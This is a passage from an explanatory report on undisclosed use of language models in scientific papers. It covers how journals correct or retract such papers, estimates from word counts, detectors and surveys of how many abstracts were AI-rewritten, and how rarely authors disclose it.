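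Journals had acted on only 15 of the 500 papers. They retracted six, formally corrected five, and changed five without notice. One paper is counted twice because it was changed without notice and later formally corrected. Only one of the five formal corrections brought the article into line with the publisher's disclosure policy. According to one correction notice, the journal had updated the acknowledgements to mention ChatGPT, but the article still had no such statement.

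Two of the papers show why the same slip can deserve different outcomes. A medical paper contained the phrase "regenerate response", which its authors said they had overlooked in their haste after using ChatGPT to edit the English of some new passages. The journal published a correction and removed the words. When the phrase turned up in the reference list of a *PLOS ONE* paper on teaching methods, the editors checked the whole list, found that 18 of its 76 references appeared not to exist, and retracted the paper.

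Leftover chatbot phrases are good evidence of carelessness, because they show that nobody read the passage properly before publication. They reveal very little about how many researchers use chatbots, because a minute of proofreading removes them, and the number found depends on which phrases people search for and how hard they look. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik believes that the known cases are probably just the tip of the iceberg, according to Horizons' *Smelling a rat with AI*. That is likely, but the total can't be calculated from the known cases.

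Later figures are scarce. *700 Research Papers Flagged for Undisclosed AI* (2025), by Enago, a company that sells editing services, reports over 700 suspected papers by November 2025. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), by the publisher MDPI, sorts the retractions reported in 2025 by cause and includes breaches associated with generative AI among the causes. There seems to be no reliable count of retractions in 2025 or 2026 that cite undeclared AI use. A count would be hard to interpret because retraction notices may be vague. One of the six notices in Glynn's collection mentioned only "nonstandard phrases", and another said that the AI use breached policy but was not the reason for the retraction.

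### Correcting or retracting

COPE updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, it now recommends retraction for "any form of misrepresentation", such as fraud, identity theft and undisclosed involvement of AI.

Read literally, this would let a journal retract a sound paper because its author used a chatbot to fix the abstract's grammar and forgot to disclose it. That would be a poor use of retraction, which readers take as a warning about the findings. It would be more workable to follow Glynn's view that journals should always enforce their disclosure rules but choose between correction and retraction based on how serious the violation is. In the grammar example, a correction that adds the disclosure statement is enough.

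An unofficial workflow in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions and have no link to misconduct. A correction would fit if the physiologist's published abstract uses "lowers" but the body of the paper correctly reports an association. If the paper's main conclusion also depends on the causal claim, the problem extends beyond the abstract's wording.

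When a concern is serious and will take several months to resolve, COPE recommends publishing an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers. Once the editor is convinced that the paper is unreliable, an unfinished investigation at the authors' institution is no reason to delay a retraction. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* requires the retraction notice to explain why the journal is retracting the article. In a case involving AI, this should mean specifying whether the problem was the missing declaration, copied work or false findings.

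An editor should refer a case to the authors' institution when she has evidence of plagiarism or of invented or altered results and can't resolve it from the documents. The institution can examine records and interview people. It can also investigate intent, which an editor can rarely judge but which is required for a US finding of research misconduct. ICMJE says that if a paper is fraudulent, editors can't assume the author's earlier work is valid and may ask the institution to vouch for it.

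### How much evidence is enough

A false accusation can damage a researcher's career and, according to Zhou and Soulière, can also backfire on the journal. An undetected copy takes credit from the people who did the work, and a redundant paper can distort a systematic review. If a language model only polished an honest abstract, failing to detect it does almost no harm.

The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the authors broke the rule, *F* the harm of acting against innocent authors, and *M* the harm of letting a real breach pass. Acting does less harm on average when

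*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If an editor thinks rejecting an innocent author's paper is nine times as bad as missing an undeclared paraphrase, she needs to be more than 90% sure before she rejects it. A polite question does far less harm. If she thinks questioning an innocent author is a quarter as bad as missing an undeclared paraphrase, she needs to be only 20% sure before she asks.

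Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the rule shows why a detector flag can be enough reason to send a letter and still not enough to reject the paper. When few submissions are rewritten, many of the flags from some detectors are wrong, and even a correct flag may be for polishing that the journal allows.

Copying does more harm than undeclared polishing, so *M* is larger and the formula requires less certainty. In practice, the editor can usually be more certain about copying, because she can compare the two papers line by line and show the authors what she found. She therefore has little reason to punish anyone for copying based on a style score.

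These are reasonable standards for each outcome:

| Outcome | Enough evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | A detector flag, a reviewer's suspicion or an odd phrase | A dislike of the authors' style |
| An added disclosure statement | The authors confirm that they used a model | A score that the authors dispute |
| Correction | A wrong number or overstated claim, with the paper's conclusions intact | Formulaic prose |
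| Rejection | A copied source, claims the authors can't support, or no answer to specific questions | A detector score alone |
| Expression of concern | Serious, credible doubts about published findings that will take months to resolve | Doubts about who wrote the sentences |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of plagiarism, redundant publication or unreliable findings | Undeclared polishing of a sound paper |
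| Referral to the institution | Evidence of plagiarism, or of invented or altered results, that needs records or interviews to resolve | A missing declaration alone |

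## Estimating how many abstracts have been rewritten

How far an editor can trust a detector flag depends partly on how many authors use language models on their abstracts. Researchers have estimated this by counting words, running detectors on large collections of papers and asking scientists. Their results for papers published in 2025 range from 12% to 77%, largely because they counted different things. The best available estimate for biomedical abstracts is 53% for all of 2025 and 68% for that December. These two figures cover any use of a model that detectably affected the wording, from polishing to writing from scratch.

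### Words that suddenly became popular

The most widely used method relies on marker words, which are ordinary words whose use rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. It compares how many abstracts contain a marker word with how many would probably have contained it if chatbots didn't exist, but it doesn't classify individual abstracts.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 15.1 million PubMed abstracts. For each word, it extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 frequencies to 2024 and compared the prediction with the real figure. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. Both words are rare, so even increases this large involve few abstracts. A more common word such as "potential" is a better guide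 to how widespread AI use is. The share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

Scientists' vocabulary changes for other reasons too, most dramatically in recent years because of Covid. But nearly all the words that surged during the pandemic described the subject of the research, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, almost all the words that surged were style words, and two-thirds of these were verbs. A new research topic can't easily explain why so many biomedical researchers started using words like "underscore" at the same time.

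### What one word can prove

Let *q* be the share of abstracts that contain a marker word and *p* the share expected from the years before ChatGPT. Let *b* be the share of abstracts that authors put through a model, and *m* the share of those that contain the word. Then

*q* = (1 − *b*) × *p* + *b* × *m*, which gives *b* = (*q* − *p*) / (*m* − *p*).

The difficulty is *m*, which depends on which models authors used and what they asked for. But *m* can't be more than 1, so

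*b* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) ≥ *q* − *p*.

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the word "these" as an example. The word appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. The simpler lower bound on the share of LLM-assisted abstracts is therefore 50% − 33% = 17%.

A third of abstracts (*p*) would have contained "these" anyway, and putting those through a model can't add to the count. The extra 17 percentage points must all come from the other 67%, so dividing by 1 − *p* raises the lower bound on the share of rewritten abstracts to 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

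Even 25% is the true share only if models put "these" in every abstract they rewrite. If they use it in 58% of those abstracts, the same counts imply that authors used a model on 68% of all abstracts. A single word therefore gives only a lower bound, which may be far below the true share.

### Combining hundreds of words

A rewritten abstract that doesn't contain the word "these" may still contain "crucial" or "insights". Researchers can therefore raise their minimum estimate by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a set.

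Kobak and his co-authors tried two sets of words that didn't overlap, one with 291 fairly rare words and the other with ten common ones, including "comprehensive", "notably" and "within". Using the simpler formula, *q* − *p*, they got floors of 13.6% and 13.4% for 2024, and reported the average, 13.5%. The close agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few odd words. The true share could still be well above 13.5%, because both sets could miss many of the same abstracts.

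Holzwarth and colleagues turned the floor into an estimate, using a list of 379 marker words from the earlier study:

1. They measured how often papers contained each word, or any word in a set, from 2018 to 2022, and extended the trend to 2025.
2. They sorted the words by frequency and built sets of increasing size, starting with the rarest words and gradually adding more common ones.
3. For each set, they calculated (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).
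4. They discarded sets whose standard error was above 2.5 percentage points, and took the highest remaining result.

As the set grows, nearly every abstract that a model rewrote will contain at least one of its words, so *m* is close to 1 and the floor is close to the true share. But if the set grows too large, nearly every human abstract also contains one of the words, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Suppose authors used a model on 65% of abstracts, and 98% of human abstracts contained a word from the set. A researcher who estimated the 98% as 98.5% would get a share of about 53% instead of 65%. This is why the fourth step discards unstable sets.

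The researchers tested the procedure on simulated data. They generated 100,000 "texts" from before ChatGPT and 100,000 from after it, with 500 marker words that models used 1.5 to 6 times as often as people did. They varied the share of later texts assigned to models from none to all, and the procedure's estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share.

This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but the simulation was easier than estimating from real abstracts. The researchers took the human word frequencies directly from the simulated earlier texts and did not have to predict how they would change. Each word also appeared independently of the others, and every AI text followed the same frequencies. Real authors may accept anything from one suggested verb to a whole new abstract. If a light edit adds no marker words, the method will miss it.

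### Estimates for 1.19 million biomedical papers

The researchers applied the procedure to 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. These are their estimates of the share with signs of AI use:

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
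| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

The last column corrects for length. A longer section gives its authors more chances to use a model and the model more chances to use a marker word. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a random 255-word extract from each section, about the length of an abstract. By this estimate, authors were about twice as likely to use a model on an abstract as on a methods passage of similar length.

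The bottom row shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether you count papers or extracts. In December 2025, 89% of papers had signs of AI use somewhere, but only 40% of random extracts did. Newspapers could reasonably report that nine in ten papers show signs of AI, but not that a model wrote nine-tenths of the text.

Kobak, who worked on both studies, at first suspected a calculation error and was convinced only after repeated checks, according to a Chinese news report (王, 2026, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*). The new estimate for 2024 abstracts, 31%, is more than twice the 13.5% minimum that the earlier study reported for that year. The two collections of abstracts differ somewhat, but the main reason for the higher estimate is surely the better formula and choice of words.

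The December figure was already somewhat out of date when the papers appeared. Journals often publish a paper six to twelve months after its authors wrote it, so the 68% mostly reflects how people were writing in the first half of 2025.

The estimates also varied by country. Among 2025 papers, the share with signs of AI use was 85% when the first author worked in South Korea, 82% in China, 39% in the United States and 28% in the UK. These figures are for full papers, so the shares for abstracts are probably lower. Countries where most people speak English natively had a combined share of 37%, compared with 72% for the rest of the world.

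This fits the idea that second-language authors gain most from AI rewriting, but the UK estimate is imprecise. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained at least one marker word, and the share rose to only 95% in 2025, so the estimate is based on a small change. Its standard error is seven points, which makes anything from about 14% to 42% plausible. In South Korea, the share rose from 72% to 96%, and the standard error is only two points.

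Some of the difference may also come from how carefully authors edit. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, so the method would count fewer of their papers.

### What people would have written anyway

Every marker-word estimate needs a value for *p*, which nobody has been able to observe since late 2022. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the astronomy blogger and journal editor telescoper (2026) quotes a September 2026 paper that makes this point and estimates that more than half of recent astronomy papers had help from a language model. According to the paper, the observed word counts are almost exact because they come from hundreds of thousands of papers, so the uncertainty lies in the assumed trend.

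A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For the comparison of countries, Holzwarth and her co-authors used a fixed set of 251 words and estimated that 68% of all 2025 papers had signs of AI use, which is lower than the 77% in the table because the set was less sensitive. The share of papers containing at least one of the words rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. Their estimate implies that the 2025 share would have been about 84% without chatbots. If the right value were 87%, the formula would give 62% instead of 68%, and if it were 90%, 50%.

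People could raise *p* by adopting the models' vocabulary. A researcher who reads "crucial" in every other abstract may start to write it unaided, and the marker-word method would count that researcher's abstract as AI-assisted. There is some evidence of this effect in speech, as words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", have become more common in podcasts and academic talks. Holzwarth and her co-authors believe the effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing. That seems likely for an increase that took three years, but the claim will become harder to defend as time passes.

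Authors can also avoid words known to be signs of AI use. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) reports that use of words such as "delve" suddenly began to fall after several studies publicised them in March and April 2024, while less famous markers such as "additionally" kept rising. Gray suggests that some authors were hiding their use of AI, while others had learned that the words were bad style. A count based on "delve" would therefore have suggested that AI rewriting was declining.

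New models also have characteristic words of their own. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from several companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the results with real abstracts on arXiv. They found that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". In the real abstracts, "together" first became rarer and then much more common, probably because older and newer models treat the word differently. "The" and "of" have become less common, which is a useful sign of rewriting because few authors would think to put them back.

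The list of 379 words dates from 2024, so it may not suit text from later models. Nearly all the words were still more common than expected in 2025, but anyone who uses the list on abstracts from 2027 should probably update it first.

### Testing the method on years before ChatGPT

Researchers can't observe what people would have written in 2026 without chatbots, but they can test how well a trend predicts the writing from years without them. Lee (2026) ran this test in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, using 398,296 Korean-language abstracts from 2018 to August 2026.

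Lee treated years such as 2022 as if they came after ChatGPT's release, predicted their word frequencies from earlier years, and looked for an excess. Since hardly anyone used a chatbot to write those abstracts, any excess would be a false alarm. For sets of words, the excess was at most 2.9 percentage points, even when Lee predicted several years ahead.

To guard against choosing words that had become more common by chance, Lee also chose the words using half of the journals and counted them in the other half. This gave lower bounds of 7.8% for 2024, 20.6% for 2025 and 33.0% for 2026. With the estimator from Holzwarth and her co-authors, the figures were 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026.

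One verb, meaning "suggest" or "imply", appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. But another early marker, meaning "contribute", fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. Lee found a similar turnover in text from models of different ages, so the likely reason is that authors had switched to newer models.

Changes in research topics may explain part of the increase. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as matters of style, the 2026 floor fell from 33.0% to 14.7%. Lee also paired each 2026 abstract with the most similar older abstract from the same journal, and the excess was 34.1 points, about as large as before. Korean abstracts almost certainly changed well beyond the normal drift, but the estimated size of the change depends on which words count as style.

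Lee is unusually explicit that the estimate also assumes that the old trend is still a fair guide and that the excess comes from text that a model processed. Lee tested the first assumption on the years before ChatGPT. No word count can fully test the second, because an author who has absorbed the models' style may write the same words unaided. Lee also cites critics who object that a shift in vocabulary isn't a calibrated measure of how many authors use AI.

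### Other ways of counting words

Gray used a more cautious method on a much wider range of research. The data came from Dimensions, a database of papers from all fields that lets users search the full text of articles. For each group of marker words, Gray found the fastest growth in use in any one year up to 2022 and assumed that use would have kept growing at that rate. The use of "additionally", for example, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

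For the main estimate, Gray counted papers that used at least two of eight words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal". In 2024, there were about 730,000 more of these papers than expected, equal to 12% of all papers. As a check, Gray also counted papers that mentioned "red", "blue" or "yellow", because there is no obvious reason why models would favour these words. The excess was only 0.6% of all papers.

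Gray's figures for titles and abstracts alone were no higher than 6.3% for any group. The method misses more rewritten abstracts than rewritten full papers because a 250-word abstract has less room for two of eight particular words, so the lower figures don't show that authors used models less on abstracts. Gray's minimum estimate for full papers is also low because a model can easily rewrite a paper without using two of these words.

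A third approach is to count how often each article uses marker words. In a 2026 study of 7.3 million articles from four publishers, Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto compared the number of marker words per 1,000 words before and after 2022. According to a summary by Holzwarth and colleagues, the share of articles with signs of AI use rose from 12% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. They consider these figures too low because the method assumes that the rates in human and AI-assisted articles don't overlap, although some people use the words often and some AI-assisted articles hardly use them.

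### Mixture models

Marker-word studies don't need to know *m*, the share of AI-rewritten abstracts that contain a given word. Other researchers try to measure *m* by having a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and counting the words in the results. They then use a mixture model to find the mix of human and AI text that best explains the word frequencies in recent papers.

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 1,121,912 papers and preprints up to September 2024. According to Gray's summary, its estimates reached 22% for computer science preprints on arXiv and 9% for the *Nature* group of journals.

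The weakness of these estimates is that they depend on how the researchers produced their AI text. One team estimated that a model had modified 18% of computer science abstracts on arXiv in early 2024, while another estimated 35%.

For example, if the researchers' model used "these" in 90% of its rewrites, the formula and the December 2025 counts would imply that authors used a model on 30% of abstracts. If a different model or prompt put the word in 60% of rewrites, the same counts would imply 63%. A real mixture model uses many words, so its estimate is more stable, but researchers still don't know which models and prompts authors chose.

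Geng and colleagues try to deal with this by fitting a mixture of several models and prompts. This is more realistic, but it means estimating more unknown quantities from the same word counts, and no list of models and prompts can cover everything authors do.

### Running a detector on thousands of papers

A detector is a natural tool for this estimate, because a false positive rate that would be unfair to one author may barely affect an average. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten of AACR's cancer journals between 2021 and 2024.

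The detector flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT, which gives a false positive rate of 0.22%. In 2024, it flagged 2,749 of 11,959, or 23%, and false positives can account for almost none of that. The share ranged from 12% at one journal to 33% at another, and authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to be flagged. The detector flagged only 10% of the methods sections, which fits the pattern in the biomedical word counts.

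Missed abstracts distort the estimate much more. If the detector missed a third of AI-rewritten abstracts, the true share would be about 34%. Nakajima and Mizuno found that a later version of Pangram missed close to a third of rewritten life-science abstracts. The corrected figure would be close to the 31% estimated for biomedical abstracts published that year, but the match may be partly luck, because the cancer journals' figure covers all submissions, including manuscripts they later rejected.

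*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* found far less AI-written text. The study ran Pangram on the main text, excluding methods, of papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021 and almost none from 2022 to 2024. Of the 2025 papers, 12.4% had at least one passage that it classed as AI-written. The share was 32% for papers from South Korea, 26% for China and 7.4% for the United States.

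The contrast with the AACR study is striking because She reports that AACR also used Pangram. The results probably differ partly because She's sample consists of published papers, many from very selective journals. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI-generated text were more likely to be rejected before peer review. Papers are also published some time after they are submitted. These reasons may not explain the whole gap for 2024, and differences in how the two studies divided up the text could also matter.

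The test for missed text was also fairly easy. She deleted a section from each of ten papers and had models write a replacement using the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged every section from three of the models and 7 of 10 abstracts from a fourth model, which was only weeks old. An author who polishes an existing abstract keeps much more of the original text, so the 12.4% is better evidence about AI-written passages than about polishing.

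### Asking researchers

Surveys avoid the problem of inferring AI use from text. Holzwarth and her co-authors compiled ten of them. In a 2023 survey of 3,838 postdoctoral researchers, 20% used chatbots to refine text. In a survey of 816 researchers between late 2023 and early 2024, 50% had used a model to fix grammar or rephrase text, and 21% had used one to draft paragraphs from their ideas. By mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley used AI to help with writing.

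Survey answers depend heavily on the question, so results from different surveys are hard to compare. When Springer Nature asked over 5,000 researchers about particular tasks, 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% said they had used it to write a first draft. Still, the survey results suggest that high estimates from word counts are believable, especially since some people may not admit to using AI.

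Surveys measure the share of researchers who use a model, which can be lower or higher than the share of papers that involve one. It can be lower because most papers have several authors. If 30% of researchers use a model when they write, and two of a paper's authors work on the text, then 51% of papers will involve a model, assuming that the two decide independently. The share of researchers can also be higher, because a researcher who has used a model once may not use it on every paper.

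Newer data confirm that scientists often use these tools for writing, but don't include a count of rewritten abstracts. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's work-related messages. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. Both studies come from companies that sell AI, and the first includes only people who had already signed up.

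### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Texts | What the figure means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts, 2024 | Floor for any AI use | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Estimate of any AI use | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, 2024 | Estimate of AI use anywhere in the paper | 52% |
| Evanko and Di Natale | Abstracts submitted to cancer journals, 2024 | Share that a detector flagged | 23% |
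| Gray | Full papers in all fields, 2024 | Floor for any AI use | 12% |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers, 2025 | Estimate from rates of marker words | 57% |
| She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Share with a passage that a detector flagged | 12.4% |
| Lee | Korean abstracts, January to August 2026 | Floor, then estimate | 33.0%, then 72.1% |

The first three rows are the easiest to reconcile because they come from overlapping teams that used words from the same list on biomedical papers from the same year. Replacing the minimum with an estimate raises the figure from 13.5% to 31%, and looking at the whole paper raises it to 52%. Quoting 13.5% as the share of abstracts that authors rewrote with AI mistakes a minimum for an estimate.

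The year matters almost as much. The estimate for biomedical abstracts rose from 9% to 53% in two years, so a 2023 figure is of little use to an editor today. Estimates also vary by field. The frequency of Gray's marker words rose most in engineering and least in philosophy, history and law, so including those three fields would lower an average across all research.

The estimates of 12.4% and 77%, the latter for full papers in 2025, are the furthest apart, but both could be roughly right. The lower figure comes from using Pangram to detect passages that read as AI-written in mostly selective journals. The higher one comes from word counts in a large open archive, which also pick up lighter editing. We would expect a large gap if most authors use a model to polish their text and few let it write whole passages.

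The estimates by Holzwarth and her co-authors are the most useful ones for the share of English-language biomedical abstracts with any AI rewriting, because they measure that share and correct a known weakness of earlier lower-bound estimates. Their estimate of 68% for December 2025 could still be off by ten points or more if past trends in vocabulary are a poor guide. Only a very large change in the words people choose without AI would bring it down to 13.5%.

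### Polished, drafted or copied

None of these methods can show what authors asked the model to do. Evanko and Di Natale say they could not tell whether a model had written text from scratch, translated it or edited it. Gray makes the same point about marker words, which can come from a model that polished one paragraph or from one that generated a whole paper.

Lee's study gives the best clue to how heavily authors rewrite. Lee had several models draft, rewrite or polish Korean abstracts, then checked which of these uses could explain the vocabulary of real 2026 abstracts. When told to polish without changing the content, the models added so few marker words that even polishing every abstract could not have produced the observed increase. Drafting could have produced it if authors had used models to draft 77% to 97% of abstracts. For rewriting from a rough draft, the range was 66% to 90%,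 based on two prominent words.

This suggests that many authors let models do more than tidy their grammar. But that inference depends on Lee's prompts and models, and a looser request to "improve" an abstract might add more marker words than Lee's polishing prompt did. The result also may not apply to English, where models write differently and many authors write in a second language.

Word counts also don't show what text the authors started with. A reworded draft and a reworded copy of another group's abstract add the same amount to *q* if they contain the same marker words. The count doesn't depend on whether the journal allowed the rewriting or whether the new abstract still matches the study.

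## How often authors disclose rewriting, and whether they should have to

Word counts suggest that authors used a language model on more than half of the biomedical abstracts published in 2025, but hardly any published papers mention it. More authors declare their use when a journal asks them at submission, but still only about one in twenty do.

### 76 papers out of 75,172

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals, all from the most-cited quarter of their fields. The journal *PNAS* published the study in February 2026. In January 2025, the two researchers looked up what each journal told authors about writing with AI:

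| Policy | Journals |
|---|---|
| AI writing allowed, disclosure required | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| AI writing banned | 27 |
| AI writing allowed, disclosure not required | 2 |

One of the two permissive journals says it doesn't ask about AI use because its office can't screen for it consistently. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of them previously had no policy.

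He and Bu then searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 for statements about AI help with writing. They used software to find passages that mentioned AI tools and a language model to check whether each passage described the authors' own writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They estimate that for every paper that disclosed AI use in those three months, about 40 showed signs of it.

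The ratio of 40 to 1 is rough. He and Bu had only 4,513 full papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most 19 papers. Their estimate of AI use, from a mixture model of the adjectives in abstracts, implies that about 17% of papers showed signs of it. If the true share were closer to the 77% that Holzwarth and her co-authors estimated for full biomedical papers in 2025, the ratio would be about 180 to 1. But the search may have missed some statements, since the reported count covers only methods and acknowledgments sections.

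Some of the journals had no policy, and Springer Nature didn't require authors to declare AI copy editing for at least part of this period, so the ratio also doesn't mean that 39 out of 40 authors broke a rule.

### Journals with and without a policy

The title of He and Bu's study says that journal policies failed to curb AI writing. They base this on 5.2 million abstracts, in which AI text grew at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy. On a logarithmic scale, growth averaged 0.042 a month with a policy and 0.059 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72).

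That result is weaker than it sounds, because the test had only about 30 monthly values for each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the figures are natural logarithms, they compound to about 66% and 103% a year, a large difference if real.

He and Bu also knew which journals had a policy in January 2025, but not when each adopted it. If a journal introduced its rule in December 2024, the study still counts the journal's 2023 papers as coming from a journal with a policy. Even papers published in early 2025 were often months old, so their authors may have written them before the rule existed.

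The comparison records only whether a journal has a policy, so a total ban counts the same as one vague sentence about transparency. The method also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so it would miss the effect of a policy that persuaded authors to stop drafting with AI and use it only to polish. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so much of the growth may be in permitted uses.

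A disclosure rule is meant to get authors who use a model to say so, not to reduce AI use. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is no more than one would expect if policies had no effect, since about 70% of journals have one. But 76 papers are too few to settle the question, and journals with a policy may publish more or fewer papers than the rest. He and Bu caution that their results don't necessarily mean the policies are ineffective.

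In late 2023, AACR's cancer journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale report that the number of flagged reviewer comments then fell from 46 to 34 before starting to rise again. They call this a drop of more than 50%, which doesn't match those counts. The ban may have had a brief effect, but the numbers are small.

### Published papers and submissions

Other searches of published papers have also found few disclosures of AI use. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB, 2025) reports that 1.7% of nearly 2,000 radiology papers disclosed it. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 papers (2.5%), 24 of them in a single journal.

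Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, report much more disclosure in 10,000 biology preprints than the other studies found, but their totals conflict. One passage gives 54% to 58%, while another implies about 30%. Only 2.2% of the preprints named both a tool and its purpose, which is closer to the other studies' results.

Some journals ask authors on the submission form whether they used AI. The JAMA Network began requiring disclosure in August 2023 and the BMJ Group in April 2024, and *JAMA* published research letters on both sets of answers in early 2026.

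According to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, authors declared AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals. The rate rose from 1.71% at the start to 5.97% by the end of October 2025. About two-thirds of the declared uses were for correcting or refining language. These figures are consistent with an earlier analysis by the same team, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, in which Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted 2,257 declarations among 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025, or 2.7%.

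AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found declarations of AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. The rate rose from 4.5% in April 2024 to 7.3% in October 2024.

AACR also requires disclosure at submission. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI. It's unclear from the quotation which authors this includes, but presumably it's those whose text the detector flagged. A quarter of all authors would be about as many as the 23% whose abstracts the detector flagged in 2024, so there would be little underreporting.

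| Where researchers looked | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers in leading journals (writing help only) | 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| Published papers in *JAMA Network Open* (writing help only) | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
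| Submissions to AACR journals, probably only those with flagged text | Probably 2024 | Under 25% |

The second row comes from Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. They found 15 declarations in 7,251 articles. The commercial detector Originality.ai flagged 195 of the articles, and 6 of those (3.1%) had a declaration.

*JAMA Network Open* allows the best comparison of disclosure rates in submissions and published articles, because Perlis and colleagues report its submissions separately. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions, about twenty times the rate in the journal's published articles. Part of the gap exists because some of the published articles predate ChatGPT. But even if all 15 declarations in published articles appeared after the journal began asking about AI use, the published rate for that period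 would be only about 0.4%.

A direct question on the submission form gets more declarations for several reasons. Authors can't finish the form without answering, whereas they can easily forget to add a sentence to the acknowledgments. They can also see from the question that the editors want to know. Researchers who count the answers don't have to guess how authors might phrase a declaration or where they might put it, and they see answers that never reach the published paper. Wolfrath and colleagues searched for a list of chatbot names, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool". The submission figures also include manuscripts that the journals later rejected and uses of AI other than writing.

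Most authors who use AI still don't disclose it when asked directly. AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, but those surveys asked about research in general, not a specific manuscript. A fairer comparison is the estimate that 31% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 showed signs of AI use. If BMJ's authors were typical, fewer than one in five of those who used a model declared it. AACR's figure is similar, though both are rough.

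### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who has trained researchers across Europe in using AI, often asks them why they don't disclose their use of it. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), Staiman says the main reason is fear that an editor or reviewer will hold it against them. Others find the rules unclear or the paperwork too long, don't notice that their word processor is using AI, or know that journals rarely check.

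Some researchers also think of AI writing as a kind of plagiarism, so they try to hide it. Staiman, who owns an editing company, reports a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts that a model wrote or translated. The account is informal and Staiman has a commercial interest, but authors who pay to remove the signs of a chatbot are unlikely to mention it in the acknowledgments.

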